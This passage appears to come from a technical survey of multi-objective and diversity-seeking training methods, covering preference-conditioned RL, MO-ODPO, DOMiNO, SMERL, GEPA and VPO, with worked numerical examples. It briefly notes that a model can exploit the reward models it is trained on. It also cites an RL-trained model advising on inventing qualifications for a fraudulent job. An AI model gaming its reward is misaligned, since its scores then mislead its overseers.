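On Humanoid, both reduced versions collapsed to a single result. Changing the penalty's strength from 0.01 to 1 made almost no difference there. Setting α to 0, so that the penalty favours identical behaviour, also caused a collapse, with a hypervolume of 2.50. On Ant, the penalty's apparent benefit is smaller than the variation between runs.

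The gain on Humanoid may come more from better behaviour than from a wider choice of behaviours. Without the penalty, expected utility was 383. If the reference point is (−100, −100), a value that also fits the other collapsed version, a single behaviour scoring 383 on both objectives would have a hypervolume of 2.33. The full method's expected utility was 511, and a single behaviour scoring 511 on both would have a hypervolume of 3.73, close to the 3.76 in the table. The full method did find several trade-offs, but these two measures can't show that they were far apart.

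### Replacing the weights after the fact

Envelope Q-learning reuses stored steps with randomly drawn weights. Hindsight relabelling instead sets the weights to the proportions that a run achieved. If a run with w = 0.8 scores (3, 4), the algorithm stores it as an example for w = 3/7, the first score's share of the total. The idea comes from tasks with a target location, where a robot arm that misses its target has still shown how to reach the place where it ended up.

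That label needn't be misleading, because these algorithms can learn the best action for given weights from imperfect experience. But the labels can cluster. If a robot keeps falling over and scoring around (3, 4), the critic, the network that predicts returns, trains mostly on weights near 3/7, and its predictions for other weights get little correction.

Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine continuous-control tasks, making 36 combinations. They trained for 150,000 steps and used at least 16 runs for the comparisons behind their main claims. Relabelling lowered expected utility in 19 combinations, raised it in one, and had no clear effect in the other 16. The largest loss was four standard deviations.

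The usual procedure replaces negative scores with zero before calculating proportions. Energy use always has a negative reward, so the new weights could never favour saving energy. Rescaling each objective corrected this flaw. It removed the harm to one algorithm on the two-objective Ant task but made no difference on two-objective Hopper, where no objective was always negative. The 19 harmful results all come from the corrected version.

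The critics' prediction errors were smaller on relabelled data in 34 of the 36 combinations, so noisy labels don't explain the damage. The amount of relabelling mattered more. On two-objective Hopper, changing the weights of half the stored steps had no noticeable effect, but changing three quarters lowered expected utility by 0.49 standard deviations, and changing all of them lowered it by 3.48. Keeping some of the requested weights was enough to maintain the critic's coverage.

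In the harmed combinations, abandoned preference mass averaged 69%, meaning that the networks achieved less than 90% of ordinary training's utility on more than two thirds of all weightings. This measure correlated strongly with the loss in expected utility, but Bonin and colleagues calculate both from the same results and acknowledge that the measure doesn't independently explain the loss. On two-objective Hopper, one algorithm had an abandoned preference mass of 100% but still offered a varied set of trade-offs, so it had lost quality generally without collapsing onto one behaviour.

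The proposed remedy mixes the two sets of weights, taking three quarters from the request and one quarter from the achieved proportions. With mixing, the average abandoned preference mass fell from 69% to 6%, and 16 of the 19 harmed combinations returned to the level of ordinary training. For most of these tasks, keeping the requested weights unchanged would therefore work about as well. The clearest exception was one algorithm on Ant, where full relabelling raised expected utility from 108 to 124 and mixing raised it further.

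### From instructions to weights

In these robot experiments, the user supplies numbers. *MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) instead lets the user give an instruction such as "open the drawer carefully". A language model separates the task from the manner and converts the manner into weights on efficiency and safety, where safety means smooth movement that uses little energy. The weights rescale and shift features inside the part of the network that chooses actions.

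In a simulated drawer-opening task, the robot's scores shifted steadily from efficiency towards safety as the five instructions went from "rapidly" to "precisely". At the two extremes, its scores were close to those of models trained separately for each objective. The separate models barely changed with the instructions, but they had no input for the weights, so the comparison is little evidence of how difficult steering is. The experiments also don't show whether rescaling features is the best way to supply the weights, because the version that appended the weights to other inputs had to start with a randomly initialised action network, while the main version started with a trained one.

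### Averaging separately trained language models

An earlier approach to language models keeps the weights out of the input altogether. *Rewarded soups* (2023) fine-tunes one copy of a model for each reward and then averages the copies' parameters:

θ = wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂

Averaging the two models' parameters produces a new policy, unlike choosing one of the models at random for each answer. A random choice between specialists in A and D gives average scores on the line between (10, 0) and (0, 9). The new policy might do B, which is better than the random choice at equal weights, or it might do something worse than either specialist. The method relies on the finding that when two models are fine-tuned from the same starting point, a model with parameters between theirs often still works.

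In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared averaging the parameters of specialist models with training a single model that reads the reward weights in its prompt. The averaged models reached the most extreme scores when the specialists were trained with online DPO, which forms its training pairs from the model's own new answers. Between those extremes, the averaged models offered worse trade-offs than the single model. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the specialists doing badly on the reward they weren't trained on.

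### Writing the weights into the prompt

MO-ODPO samples weights in steps of 0.1 and puts them before the user's request, for example as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The model then produces two answers. Separate reward models, which are not given the weights, score each answer on both objectives, and the algorithm calculates the weighted totals. A DPO update makes the answer with the higher total more likely relative to the other. Over many prompts, the same model learns to give different answers under different weights.

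The experiments used two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 and two pairs of conflicting rewards. For dialogue, the pair was helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. For summaries of Reddit posts, one reward favoured comprehensive summaries, while the other measured whether the source supported the summary and tended to favour shorter ones.

Gupta and colleagues tested 11 weightings, from all the weight on one objective to all on the other. The average scores were spread fairly evenly along the front and dominated those of the other methods, except for the averaged online-DPO specialists. MO-ODPO also beat each baseline by 3 to 15 percentage points when a separate model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, judged the answers. A separate judge is useful because a model can learn to exploit the reward models used in its training.

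Even so, the answers to an individual prompt may not change much with the weights. In one published example, a user asked how to get a bank job with a fake identity. MO-ODPO listed several risks when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8 and gave a brief refusal when it had 0.2, but it advised against the plan both times. The answers of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of prompt varied much more, from a refusal to advice on making up qualifications. A wider range of answers isn't necessarily better if one end of it is harmful.

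The choice of training weights could also cause collapse. In dialogue, drawing weights mostly near the extremes produced a model that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In summarisation, drawing them mostly near equality produced answers clustered around one point on the front. Drawing all weights equally often worked best for dialogue, while drawing the extremes somewhat more often worked best for summaries. After one pass through the summarisation data, the scores covered only a small range, but further training widened it considerably.

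### Treating weights as targets

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also put the weights in the prompt, but they train the model for more than a high weighted total. Their method, multi-objective control (MOC), rescales the rewards and compares the average reward vector with the weights. If the mean squared difference exceeds a threshold, training adds a penalty. At weights of (0.3, 0.7), the penalty pulls the rescaled scores towards 0.3 and 0.7, even if that means lowering a score.

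With this penalty, the weights describe the result a user wants, rather than exchange rates between objectives as in a weighted sum. A weighted sum assumes that a user always wants more of every objective with a positive weight, but He et al. argue that a higher reward is not always better for a user who wants a particular balance. To avoid giving up too much reward, MOC combines the weighted sum with the penalty. It recalculates their proportions during training by looking for an update that improves both.

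He and colleagues trained models from the Llama family on two pairs of rewards, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness, again using 11 weightings. On both pairs, the results fell in the same order as the weights, giving a rank correlation of 1.00. Separate models trained on five fixed weightings also scored 1.00. Rank correlation ignores the size of the changes, so a model whose scores changed by only a thousandth at each step could get the same result.

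The table gives two other measures that are more informative, hypervolume and spread. Spread is the average distance between the mean reward vectors at different weights. Rewards-in-Context is a supervised method that puts desired reward levels in the prompt.

| Method | Humour and helpfulness: hypervolume | Spread | Harmlessness and helpfulness: hypervolume | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 1.44 | 10.22 | 1.60 |
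| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 1.26 | 9.26 | 1.36 |
| Separate models | 6.77 | 1.06 | 9.05 | 1.11 |
| Averaged parameters | 6.10 | 1.01 | 8.91 | 1.02 |

On humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was more than twice that of Rewards-in-Context, but its spread was only 14% larger. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from higher scores. If the 11 results lay evenly along a straight line, a spread of 1.44 would put the ends of the line about 3.6 reward units apart. The model also gave sensible results for weights not used in training, though these lay between the extremes that were. Reward models, not human judges, scored the results, so these distances don't establish how different the answers would seem to a reader.

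### Steerability and diversity

Steerability is how reliably a model's behaviour changes when the user changes the reward weights. It doesn't measure how much the answers vary when the prompt and the weights stay the same. He et al. call their spread measure "diversity", but it compares average rewards at different weights, as do the fronts that Gupta et al. plot. Neither would change if the model always gave the same answer to a given prompt at a given setting, as long as the average rewards stayed the same.

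A search program that draws 30 answers from such a model gets a best@30 no higher than the score of a single answer. Training gives a conditioned model little reason to vary its answers, because once the weights are fixed, the weighted total is a single reward and the pressures that narrow behaviour in ordinary training apply again. The penalty in D³PO compares behaviour under different weights, so it doesn't require variety under the same weights. Conditioning doesn't guarantee variety between settings either. The weight-conditioned baseline that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained collapsed on maze tasks.

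A program can use a steerable network to produce a varied pool of answers by drawing new weights for each one. On the five behaviours, with weights drawn uniformly, a network that responds perfectly to the weights would produce D 33% of the time, B 38% and A 29%. It would never produce C, and if the final score used equal weights, 62% of the samples would score worse than B. Drawing different weights helps with such a score only if the network does not reliably find the best answer for the final weights, so that an answer aimed at another trade-off sometimes scores higher.

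## How can a task with one reward be given several objectives?

The methods so far start from a task with several rewards, but many tasks have only one, such as whether a robot reaches a target or how many questions a language model answers with a given prompt. Designers can create more objectives by splitting the score, adding hints to it, rewarding policies for differing from one another, or treating each test case as an objective. Often they still want a single good result and use the extra objectives only to help the search find it.

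### Splitting the score

Many search algorithms make small changes and keep those that raise the score. They stop at a local optimum, a solution with no better neighbour, even if a much better solution lies further away. Multi-objectivisation, a technique named in 2001, can help them escape. Suppose the score is the sum of two parts, and the algorithm can get from solution X to solution Z only through solution Y.

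| Solution | First part | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 5 |

An algorithm that compares scores stops at X because Y scores lower. If it instead compares the parts and accepts any neighbour that the current solution doesn't dominate, it can move from X to Y and then to Z, which dominates Y.

According to *Multiobjectivization by decomposition of scalar cost functions* (2008), the only possible effect of splitting a score in two is to create plateaus of solutions that dominance can't rank. If one solution is at least as good as another on both parts, its sum is at least as good too, so splitting can remove a comparison between two solutions but never reverse it. For an algorithm that stores only its current solution, the number of local optima stays the same or falls.

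However, some of the lost comparisons were useful. If Y scored (1, 4), for a total of 5, an ordinary search would move from X to Y and stay there. With the score split, the algorithm could move back to X.

Many multi-objective algorithms also keep an archive of the non-dominated solutions found so far and reject any new solution that an archived one dominates. If the archive already held a solution scoring (2, 2), the algorithm would reject Y and be stuck at X again. The 2008 analysis worked through four example functions. On each, either splitting the score or using an archive changed whether the running time grew polynomially or exponentially with the size of the problem, and the change could speed up the search or slow it down.

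*Multi-Objectivizing Sum-of-the-Parts Combinatorial Optimization Problems by Random Objective Decomposition* (2019) tested splitting on two standard problems, including finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and found that the benefit also depends strongly on the correlation between the two parts. Splitting changes nothing if the parts always rise and fall together, because every pair of solutions can still be ranked. If the parts always move in opposite directions, no solution dominates any other, so the search has nothing to guide it.

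### Adding an objective

A designer can instead keep the original score and add a second objective, which can also rank solutions that tie on the first. *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?* (Brockhoff et al., 2007) shows that adding an objective can make the same problem much easier or practically impossible to solve.

In one test problem, a solution is a string of n zeros and ones. Most strings score one point for each zero. Strings made of some ones followed by some zeros, such as 1000 and 1100 when n = 4, all score n + 1, and the string of all ones scores n + 2. A simple evolutionary algorithm keeps one string, flips bits at random, and accepts the result if the score doesn't fall. It first moves towards strings with many zeros, and so reaches the beginning of the path from 1000 to 1111. It then wanders back and forth along the path, because all the strings before the last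 have the same score. The expected number of attempts needed to reach the string of all ones grows as n³.

If the number of ones is added as a second objective, every step towards 1111 is an improvement, and the expected number of attempts grows no faster than n² log n. If the number of zeros is added instead, every step towards 1000 is an improvement. The algorithm then has to turn all the remaining zeros into ones in a single step, and the number of attempts is almost certain to grow exponentially.

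Two scores that are hard to optimize separately can be easier to optimize together. Brockhoff and colleagues combined the original score with its mirror image, in which zeros and ones swap roles. Optimizing either score alone takes about n³ attempts, but n² log n are enough for both together. Along the path where the original score is flat, the mirrored score increases with the number of ones, so each score guides the search where the other is flat.

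The helpful objective doesn't lead to lasting variety, because the string of all ones is best on both objectives and the front is therefore a single point. With the harmful objective and four bits, the front consists of 0000, 1000 and 1111, though Brockhoff and colleagues overlook 1000. This front is larger, but on long strings the search almost never finds the solution the designer wanted.

### Hints for a learning agent

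Reinforcement learning has its own version of added objectives, called shaping rewards. A designer assigns each state a potential Φ, an estimate of how promising it is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, a run through states with potentials 0, 2, 5 and 9 gets an extra reward of 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, which is the last potential minus the first. If all runs start at the same potential and end at the same potential, every policy gets the same extra reward, so shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

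A designer with several hints about good behaviour can add each hint to its own copy of the reward and treat the copies as objectives. Brys, Nowé and colleagues proposed combining such signals according to the agent's confidence in each, in *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence* (2014). They stress that these problems involve no trade-offs, because a policy that is nearly optimal for one objective is nearly optimal for all of them. Adding these hints therefore doesn't protect against collapse.

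The objectives have to conflict to produce different behaviours. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes EMOGI, a method for creating computer-game characters with different playing styles. EMOGI adds style objectives to a performance objective and optimises them with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that favours non-dominated solutions and, among those, the ones with the largest crowding distance. In later studies, the style objectives alone were enough to produce varied characters. The designers have to know in advance which styles they want, since the algorithm only promotes variety in the objectives they define.

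### Making difference an objective

With novelty search, the designer doesn't have to list styles, only choose measurements that describe behaviour, such as a robot's final position. The algorithm scores each new behaviour by its distance from the most similar earlier ones, and this novelty score can serve as a second objective alongside the reward. Suppose a robot that walks gets a reward of 100 and a novelty score of 1, one that hops gets 90 and 3, and one that lies on its back and twitches gets 0 and 9. None dominates another, so all three are on the front, even though the twitching robot earns no reward. Novelty scores fall as similar behaviours accumulate, so the front keeps changing during the search.

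Quality-diversity methods compare rewards only between similar behaviours. MAP-Elites, one of the best known, divides the space of behaviour measurements into cells and keeps the highest-scoring solution in each. If the measurement is how often a robot's left foot touches the ground, a fast hopper competes with other hoppers but not with walkers. Reward vectors can't distinguish the earlier behaviours B and B′, which used different methods but had the same vector, whereas an archive can keep both if the measurements put them in different cells. The archive also keeps useless behaviours, such as twitching on the floor, if they score highest in their cells.

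Designers who want every behaviour to be good can set a minimum reward. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues did this in 2020 with a method called SMERL, and DOMiNO, from Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, solves the problem in this form:

maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ), subject to v(πᵢ) ≥ αv* for every policy i

Here v(πᵢ) is the policy's value on the task's own reward, v* is the best achievable value, and α is a number from 0 to 1. If the best policy earns 1,000 and α is 0.9, the algorithm searches for the most varied set of policies that each earn at least 900. Setting α to 1 allows only optimal policies, while at 0 the reward hardly matters, provided that it can't be negative.

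A constraint on the task reward limits how much of it can be lost for the sake of diversity, in the task's own units. Adding a diversity bonus with a fixed weight sets no such limit, because a large enough bonus can outweigh any loss of reward.

### How DOMiNO measures and rewards difference

DOMiNO describes each policy by its expected features ψ, the average of some measurements φ over everything the policy does. For simulated robots, these are the positions and velocities of the joints. Diversity is half the sum, over all policies, of the squared distance from each policy's ψ to that of its nearest neighbour. The gradient of this quantity gives policy i an extra reward at every step:

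r_d = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ), where j is the policy nearest to i

Suppose a policy stands on its left leg 60% of the time and on its right leg 20%, while its nearest neighbour stands on each leg 40% of the time. The difference is (0.2, −0.2), so the policy gets a reward of 0.2 for each moment on its left leg and −0.2 for each moment on its right. This reward encourages the policy to increase its existing differences from its neighbour.

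Each policy trains on r_d + μr, where r is the task reward. The algorithm raises the multiplier μ when the policy's value is below αv* and lowers it when the value is above. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) describes the result as a switch between two modes, in which a policy concentrates on the task until it is good enough and then on being different. Nobody knows v* in advance, so DOMiNO trains one policy on the task reward alone and uses that policy's current value as an estimate of v*.

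Policies can also become more different than is useful. In a second version, Zahavy and colleagues multiply r_d by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is a target distance. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance, 0 at the target, and −7 at twice the target, where the negative value pulls the policies back together.

With a reward for standing upright, DOMiNO found policies that stood on both legs, balanced on either one, held the free leg forwards or backwards, spread the legs or stamped. All had high task rewards. A single network produces all these behaviours, and a label given as input selects which one it performs. Unlike the weights in a preference-conditioned policy, the label has no meaning before training, so a user has to watch the behaviours to learn which one each label produces.

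Later methods keep the constraint and change other parts. *Trajectory First* (2025) also measures diversity by squared distances between nearest neighbours. *Dual-Force* (2025) learns from a fixed dataset and sets the minimum as a share of an expert's value rather than of the best achievable value.

A minimum set as a share of the best value works only if the values are positive, as with C-MORL's limits. SMERL avoids this problem by requiring each policy's return to be within a fixed distance ε of the best return.

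### A test under changed conditions

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) uses varied policies as a safeguard against changes in the environment. A robot that knows only the shortest path through a forest fails when a tree falls across it, but one that has practised several paths can switch to another.

SMERL trains one network with a label z that stays fixed throughout each run. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the label from the states the robot visits. In each state the robot can earn a bonus of log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the true label and p is the probability of guessing it by chance. With five labels, p is 0.2. The bonus is about 1.5 if q is 0.9, zero if q is 0.2, and −1.4 if q is 0.05. The robot gets the bonus only if the run's return is within ε of the best return an ordinary agent achieved.

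Kumar and colleagues trained three simulated robots without disturbances, then tested them with an obstacle in the way, a brief force on one joint, or motors that stopped working for a time. In each new situation, the program ran each of the five policies once, picked the one with the highest return, and ran it five more times to measure its performance.

SMERL was at least as robust as SAC, the algorithm it builds on, with every robot and every kind of disturbance. SAC with five labels but no bonus usually did better than SAC with one policy, so having five attempts accounts for part of the gain. SMERL did better than both, which suggests that the differences between its policies also helped. Adding the bonus to every run, including poor ones, was mostly no better than SMERL and sometimes worse, though it did better on one robot when motors failed. The averages come from only three training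 runs.

Detailed scores for one robot, which had to run to a target, show where the benefit came from. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Force | Return of policy 5, the best without any force | Best return of the five policies | Policy with the best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −72 | 5 |
| 100 | −84 | −84 | 5 |
| 300 | −424 | −223 | 1 |
| 500 | −670 | −284 | 3 |
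| 700 | −914 | −770 | 3 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 | 2 |

Switching to an alternative policy did not help when there was no force or a weak one. At a force of 500, switching from policy 5 to policy 3 removed more than half of the loss, and at 900 no policy worked. Without any force, policy 3 had the worst return of the five, −133, so a stricter minimum might have excluded the policy that turned out most useful. Designers must choose ε before they know which disturbances will occur.

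Kumar and colleagues also describe when the approach should work. The best policy for the changed environment must be within ε of the best in the original one, and must lead to the same movements in both. A path that avoids the fallen tree meets this condition, but a way of recovering from a violent push doesn't, because the robot never needs it in training. It must also be acceptable for the robot to fail a few times while it looks for a policy that works.

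### Minimums on averages

The constraint in SMERL and DOMiNO applies to each policy separately. A minimum on the average reward of a single stochastic policy has a weaker effect. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) considers two objectives for a language model under such a minimum. The first is to stay as close as possible to the original model. Its optimum has the same form as in ordinary training with a KL penalty, so the minimum alone adds no variety. The method therefore uses the second objective, which is to maximise entropy.

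In the earlier example with two right answers and one wrong one, maximizing entropy while requiring an average reward of at least 0.9 gives each right answer a probability of 45% and the wrong one 10%. An entropy bonus of a suitable strength would produce the same policy. With a minimum reward, the designer doesn't have to guess that strength, but the model still gives the wrong answer as often as the minimum allows.

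*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley et al., 2019) treats diversity as a constraint. The agent receives a vector of measurements and has to bring their averages into a target region. In a grid world, the constraints limited the length of the route and the chance of hitting a rock, and required the agent to visit places nearly equally often. The algorithm meets such constraints by choosing one of several policies at random before each run. The constraints apply only to the mixture of policies, so each policy can visit just one corner of the grid as long as the mixture covers all of it. Some policies may also hit rocks more often than the limit allows.

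### Several guesses at the right reward

Uncertainty about the reward is another source of objectives. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution over several and scores a set of samples together. One version takes the highest reward in the set under each possible reward function, then averages these values over the distribution.

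Suppose three reward functions are possible, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and each accepts a different answer. If the policy gives the accepted answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, training maximises

0.6(1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ) + 0.35(1 − (1 − p₂)ⁿ) + 0.05(1 − (1 − p₃)ⁿ)

| Samples | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 63% | 37% | 0% |
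| 10 | 41% | 37% | 22% |

As in best-of-k training, varied answers help only when there are several samples. The paper proves that the optimum always covers the most probable reward functions and leaves out the rest. In this example, with two samples, it leaves out the third answer. The amount of variety is therefore predictable, but only in simple cases like this one, where each reward function accepts a single answer.

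The variety appears among the answers of one policy, which is what a search program needs. It is worth having only if the designer is unsure which reward function is right. If the designer knows that the first one is right, the other two only divert samples to wrong answers.

### Every test case as an objective

Many single scores are averages over test cases, such as the share of tests a program passes. The designer can then get several objectives just by using the score on each test case as a separate objective.

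Lexicase selection treats each test case as a separate objective. It is used in genetic programming, where an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly picks existing programs as parents and makes altered copies of them. For each parent, lexicase selection puts the test cases in a new random order. It keeps the programs that do best on the first case, then those among them that do best on the second, and so on until one is left. If several remain after the last case, it picks one at random.

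Each choice thus ranks programs lexicographically, with a random test case given top priority. If program A dominates program B, B is never chosen, because A survives every step that B survives and does better on at least one case. A program that solves one rare case and fails all the others can still become a parent whenever that case comes first.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the prompts of language-model systems. It picks a prompt from a pool and runs the system on a few training examples. A language model then reads the record of what happened, including feedback such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate set of validation examples.

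The parent is not simply the prompt with the best average. Suppose the pool contains three prompts and there are four validation examples.

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.65 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

GEPA finds the best score on each example and lists the prompts that achieve it. P leads on examples 1, 2 and 3, and Q leads on example 4. GEPA then removes any listed prompt that another one dominates. A fourth prompt scoring 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0 would be listed because it ties with P on example 1, but GEPA would remove it because P dominates it. Finally, GEPA picks a parent prompt with probability proportional to the number of examples on which that prompt leads, so it picks P 75% of the time and Q 25%.

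R never becomes a parent, although it has the best average and no other prompt dominates it. GEPA therefore selects parents from only part of the Pareto front, the prompts that score highest when a single example has all the weight. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average in the whole pool, which here is R. In practice, a good all-round prompt will seldom be excluded from selection this way, because many scores only mark an answer right or wrong, and such a prompt then ties for the top score on many examples.

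The rule keeps Q's solution to example 4 available. An algorithm that always rewrites the prompt with the best average would work only on R and lose whatever Q does differently. Agrawal and colleagues compare GEPA's rule to MAP-Elites, and the pool resembles an archive with one cell for each example.

### Does the selection rule help?

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it and keeping the rest of GEPA the same. One alternative always rewrites the prompt with the best average score. Another, beam search, keeps the four prompts with the best average scores. The researchers ran the tests with Qwen3 8B on four tasks: answering questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), following instructions (IFBench), checking claims against documents (HoVer), and getting help from an outside model without revealing private information (PUPA).

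| Selection rule | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Always the best prompt | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Beam search | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

GEPA's rule improved the average by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best prompt, and was ahead on every task. Beam search, which also keeps several prompts, gained only 5.1 points, so keeping several wasn't enough by itself. The prompts with the best averages may all be slight variations on one approach, while prompts that score best on different examples are more likely to contain different ideas.

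This is direct evidence that treating examples as separate objectives can improve a single final score, but it comes from one model and four tasks. Scores in this setting can also change a lot for other reasons. When Agrawal and colleagues added a step that combines parts of two prompt systems, GEPA's score on IFBench fell from 38.6 to 28.2, a larger change than any the selection rule produced on that task.

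Their best-known result is weaker evidence about diversity. In the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the system. But GRPO changes the model's parameters and learns from a number, while GEPA changes the prompt and learns from written feedback. The comparison can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the selection rule. (The use of test-case vectors to train a model's parameters is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

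GEPA usually keeps a varied pool of prompts only to find one good prompt. When the examples are themselves the problems to solve, it can also keep the best result for each one. Agrawal and colleagues used it this way to write programs for an AMD processor, with GPT-4o as the model, and measured how fully the programs used the processor's vector units. Ten rounds of ordinary revision reached an average of 4.3%. The best programs from GEPA's whole search averaged 30.5%, and a single prompt it produced reached 26.9%, so using one prompt for all the problems kept most of the gain. Some of the remaining difference may come from the larger number of attempts in the full search.

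### Extra metrics when only one matters

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs and automatic tests to score them. Users can supply several metrics. In a 2025 white paper on the system, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report that optimising several metrics often improves the result on the one that matters. They suggest that programs which excel on different metrics tend to differ in structure, so the language model proposes more varied programs when shown them as examples.

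The white paper's ablations don't compare using one metric with using several. They cover two tasks, faster matrix multiplication and the kissing-number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size. Novikov and colleagues removed the evolutionary process, the background information in the prompt, the evolution of the prompt's instructions, the ability to change the whole program, and the larger language model. Each removal made the results worse.

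GEPA's ablation makes the claim more plausible but doesn't settle it. GEPA's objectives are the scores on individual examples, which make up the final score, so progress on any example raises the average unless other examples get worse. An extra metric, such as a program's length, may have no such connection to the final score. It may lead the search toward better programs, as counting ones did in Brockhoff and colleagues' problem, or away from them, as counting zeros did.

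## Can training on a reward vector improve one final score?

GEPA and AlphaEvolve use several scores to guide a search, but the language model that writes the candidates stays the same. If it keeps writing nearly identical answers, the search has little to choose from. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore train the model itself on the reward vector, using a method called Vector Policy Optimization (VPO). After training, a program samples many answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest total under a single fixed weighting. On several tasks, training for many weightings produced a higher-scoring best answer than training directly for that one weighting.

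### One reward for a set of answers

VPO's prompt asks for three different answers in a single response, a format from *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026). The model writes the answers one after another, so each can depend on the ones before it. The training program computes a reward vector for each answer and draws 100 random weightings, with all possible weightings equally likely. For each weighting, it takes the highest weighted total among the three answers. The average of these 100 maxima is the reward for the whole response:

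R(S) = average over **w** of the highest **w** · r(y) among the answers y in S

On the five behaviours, with w uniform between 0 and 1, the exact averages are as follows.

| Answers in the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| B, B | 6.50 |
| B, C | 6.60 |
| A, B | 6.79 |
| A, D | 7.13 |
| B, D | 7.17 |
| A, B, D | 7.45 |

For the pair B and D, D has the higher total when w is below 1/3 and contributes 2.50 to the average. B has the higher total otherwise and contributes 4.67. Writing B a second time does not raise the average.

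The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO compares their rewards. A response with B and D becomes more likely relative to one with B twice, even if the final score uses equal weights, where D scores only 4.5.

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation had long used the same kind of average, the R2 indicator, to judge sets of results. In *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities*, Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2023) define a general version that accepts any scalarisation. They prove that adding a result never lowers the score and that a given result adds less to a larger set. For example, D adds 2.13 to a set that contains only A, but 0.67 to a set that contains A and B.

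The original R2 indicator used Chebyshev scalarisation, but VPO uses weighted sums, so C adds nothing to the score once B and D are in the set. With Chebyshev scalarisation, C would still be the best option for some weights and would raise the score.

### What the best sets contain

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if a response can hold every supported answer, every optimal set contains all of them. In the example, the best set with three places is A, B and D. If the response can't hold them all, every optimal set fills every place with a different answer, and at least one optimal set contains only supported answers. With two places, the best set is B and D.

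Leaving out a supported answer lowers the set's score because random weights sometimes fall in the range where only that answer wins. For D, this happens a third of the time. An unsupported answer is never necessary because a mixture of supported ones does at least as well. For example, an even mixture of B and D averages (4, 7), which dominates C. The pair B and C scores 6.60. Replacing C with B gives 6.50, and replacing it with D gives 7.17. The average of these two scores is 6.83, which is higher than 6.60, so at least one replacement must be an improvement.

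When the set has room for all the supported answers, the best set includes the best answer for whatever weighting the final score uses. A smaller set may leave that answer out. For example, if the final weighting were w = 0.8, the better of B and D would score 7.4, while A would score 8.0.

The distribution of the random weights also affects which answers are kept. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) takes the best image's score in each of several target categories and adds these scores up for the group. This is equivalent to putting all the weight on one objective at a time. Of the five behaviours, the best pair would then be A and D. B would be left out, much as GEPA never picks a good all-round prompt as a parent. This suits the paper's goal of covering every category. On a measure of fairness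 in the appearance of generated people, the method improved the image model SD3.5-M by 0.22 to 0.36 and FLUX.1-dev by 0.07 to 0.19.

### When a perfect answer exists

The proposition explains less about VPO's results than it may seem to. In most of the experiments, one possible answer, such as a program that passes all its tests, gets full marks on every component. That answer dominates all the others, so it is the only supported answer, and any set that contains it is optimal.

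Variety is useful on these tasks because the model often can't find the perfect answer. Suppose it can write one program that passes only the first of two tests and another that passes only the second. Under equal weights, each program scores 0.5, so the best score from the pair is also 0.5. Under random weights, repeating the first program scores 0.5 on average, while the pair scores 0.75 because one of the two always passes the test with the larger weight. VPO therefore preserves both partial solutions, which later training or a search program may combine.

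Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for how VPO can beat direct training on the final weighting. An answer that scores badly under the final weights can still earn credit under others, so the model keeps more strategies long enough to improve them. They note that their proof describes the best possible sets, which training may not find.

### Why random weights and several answers must go together

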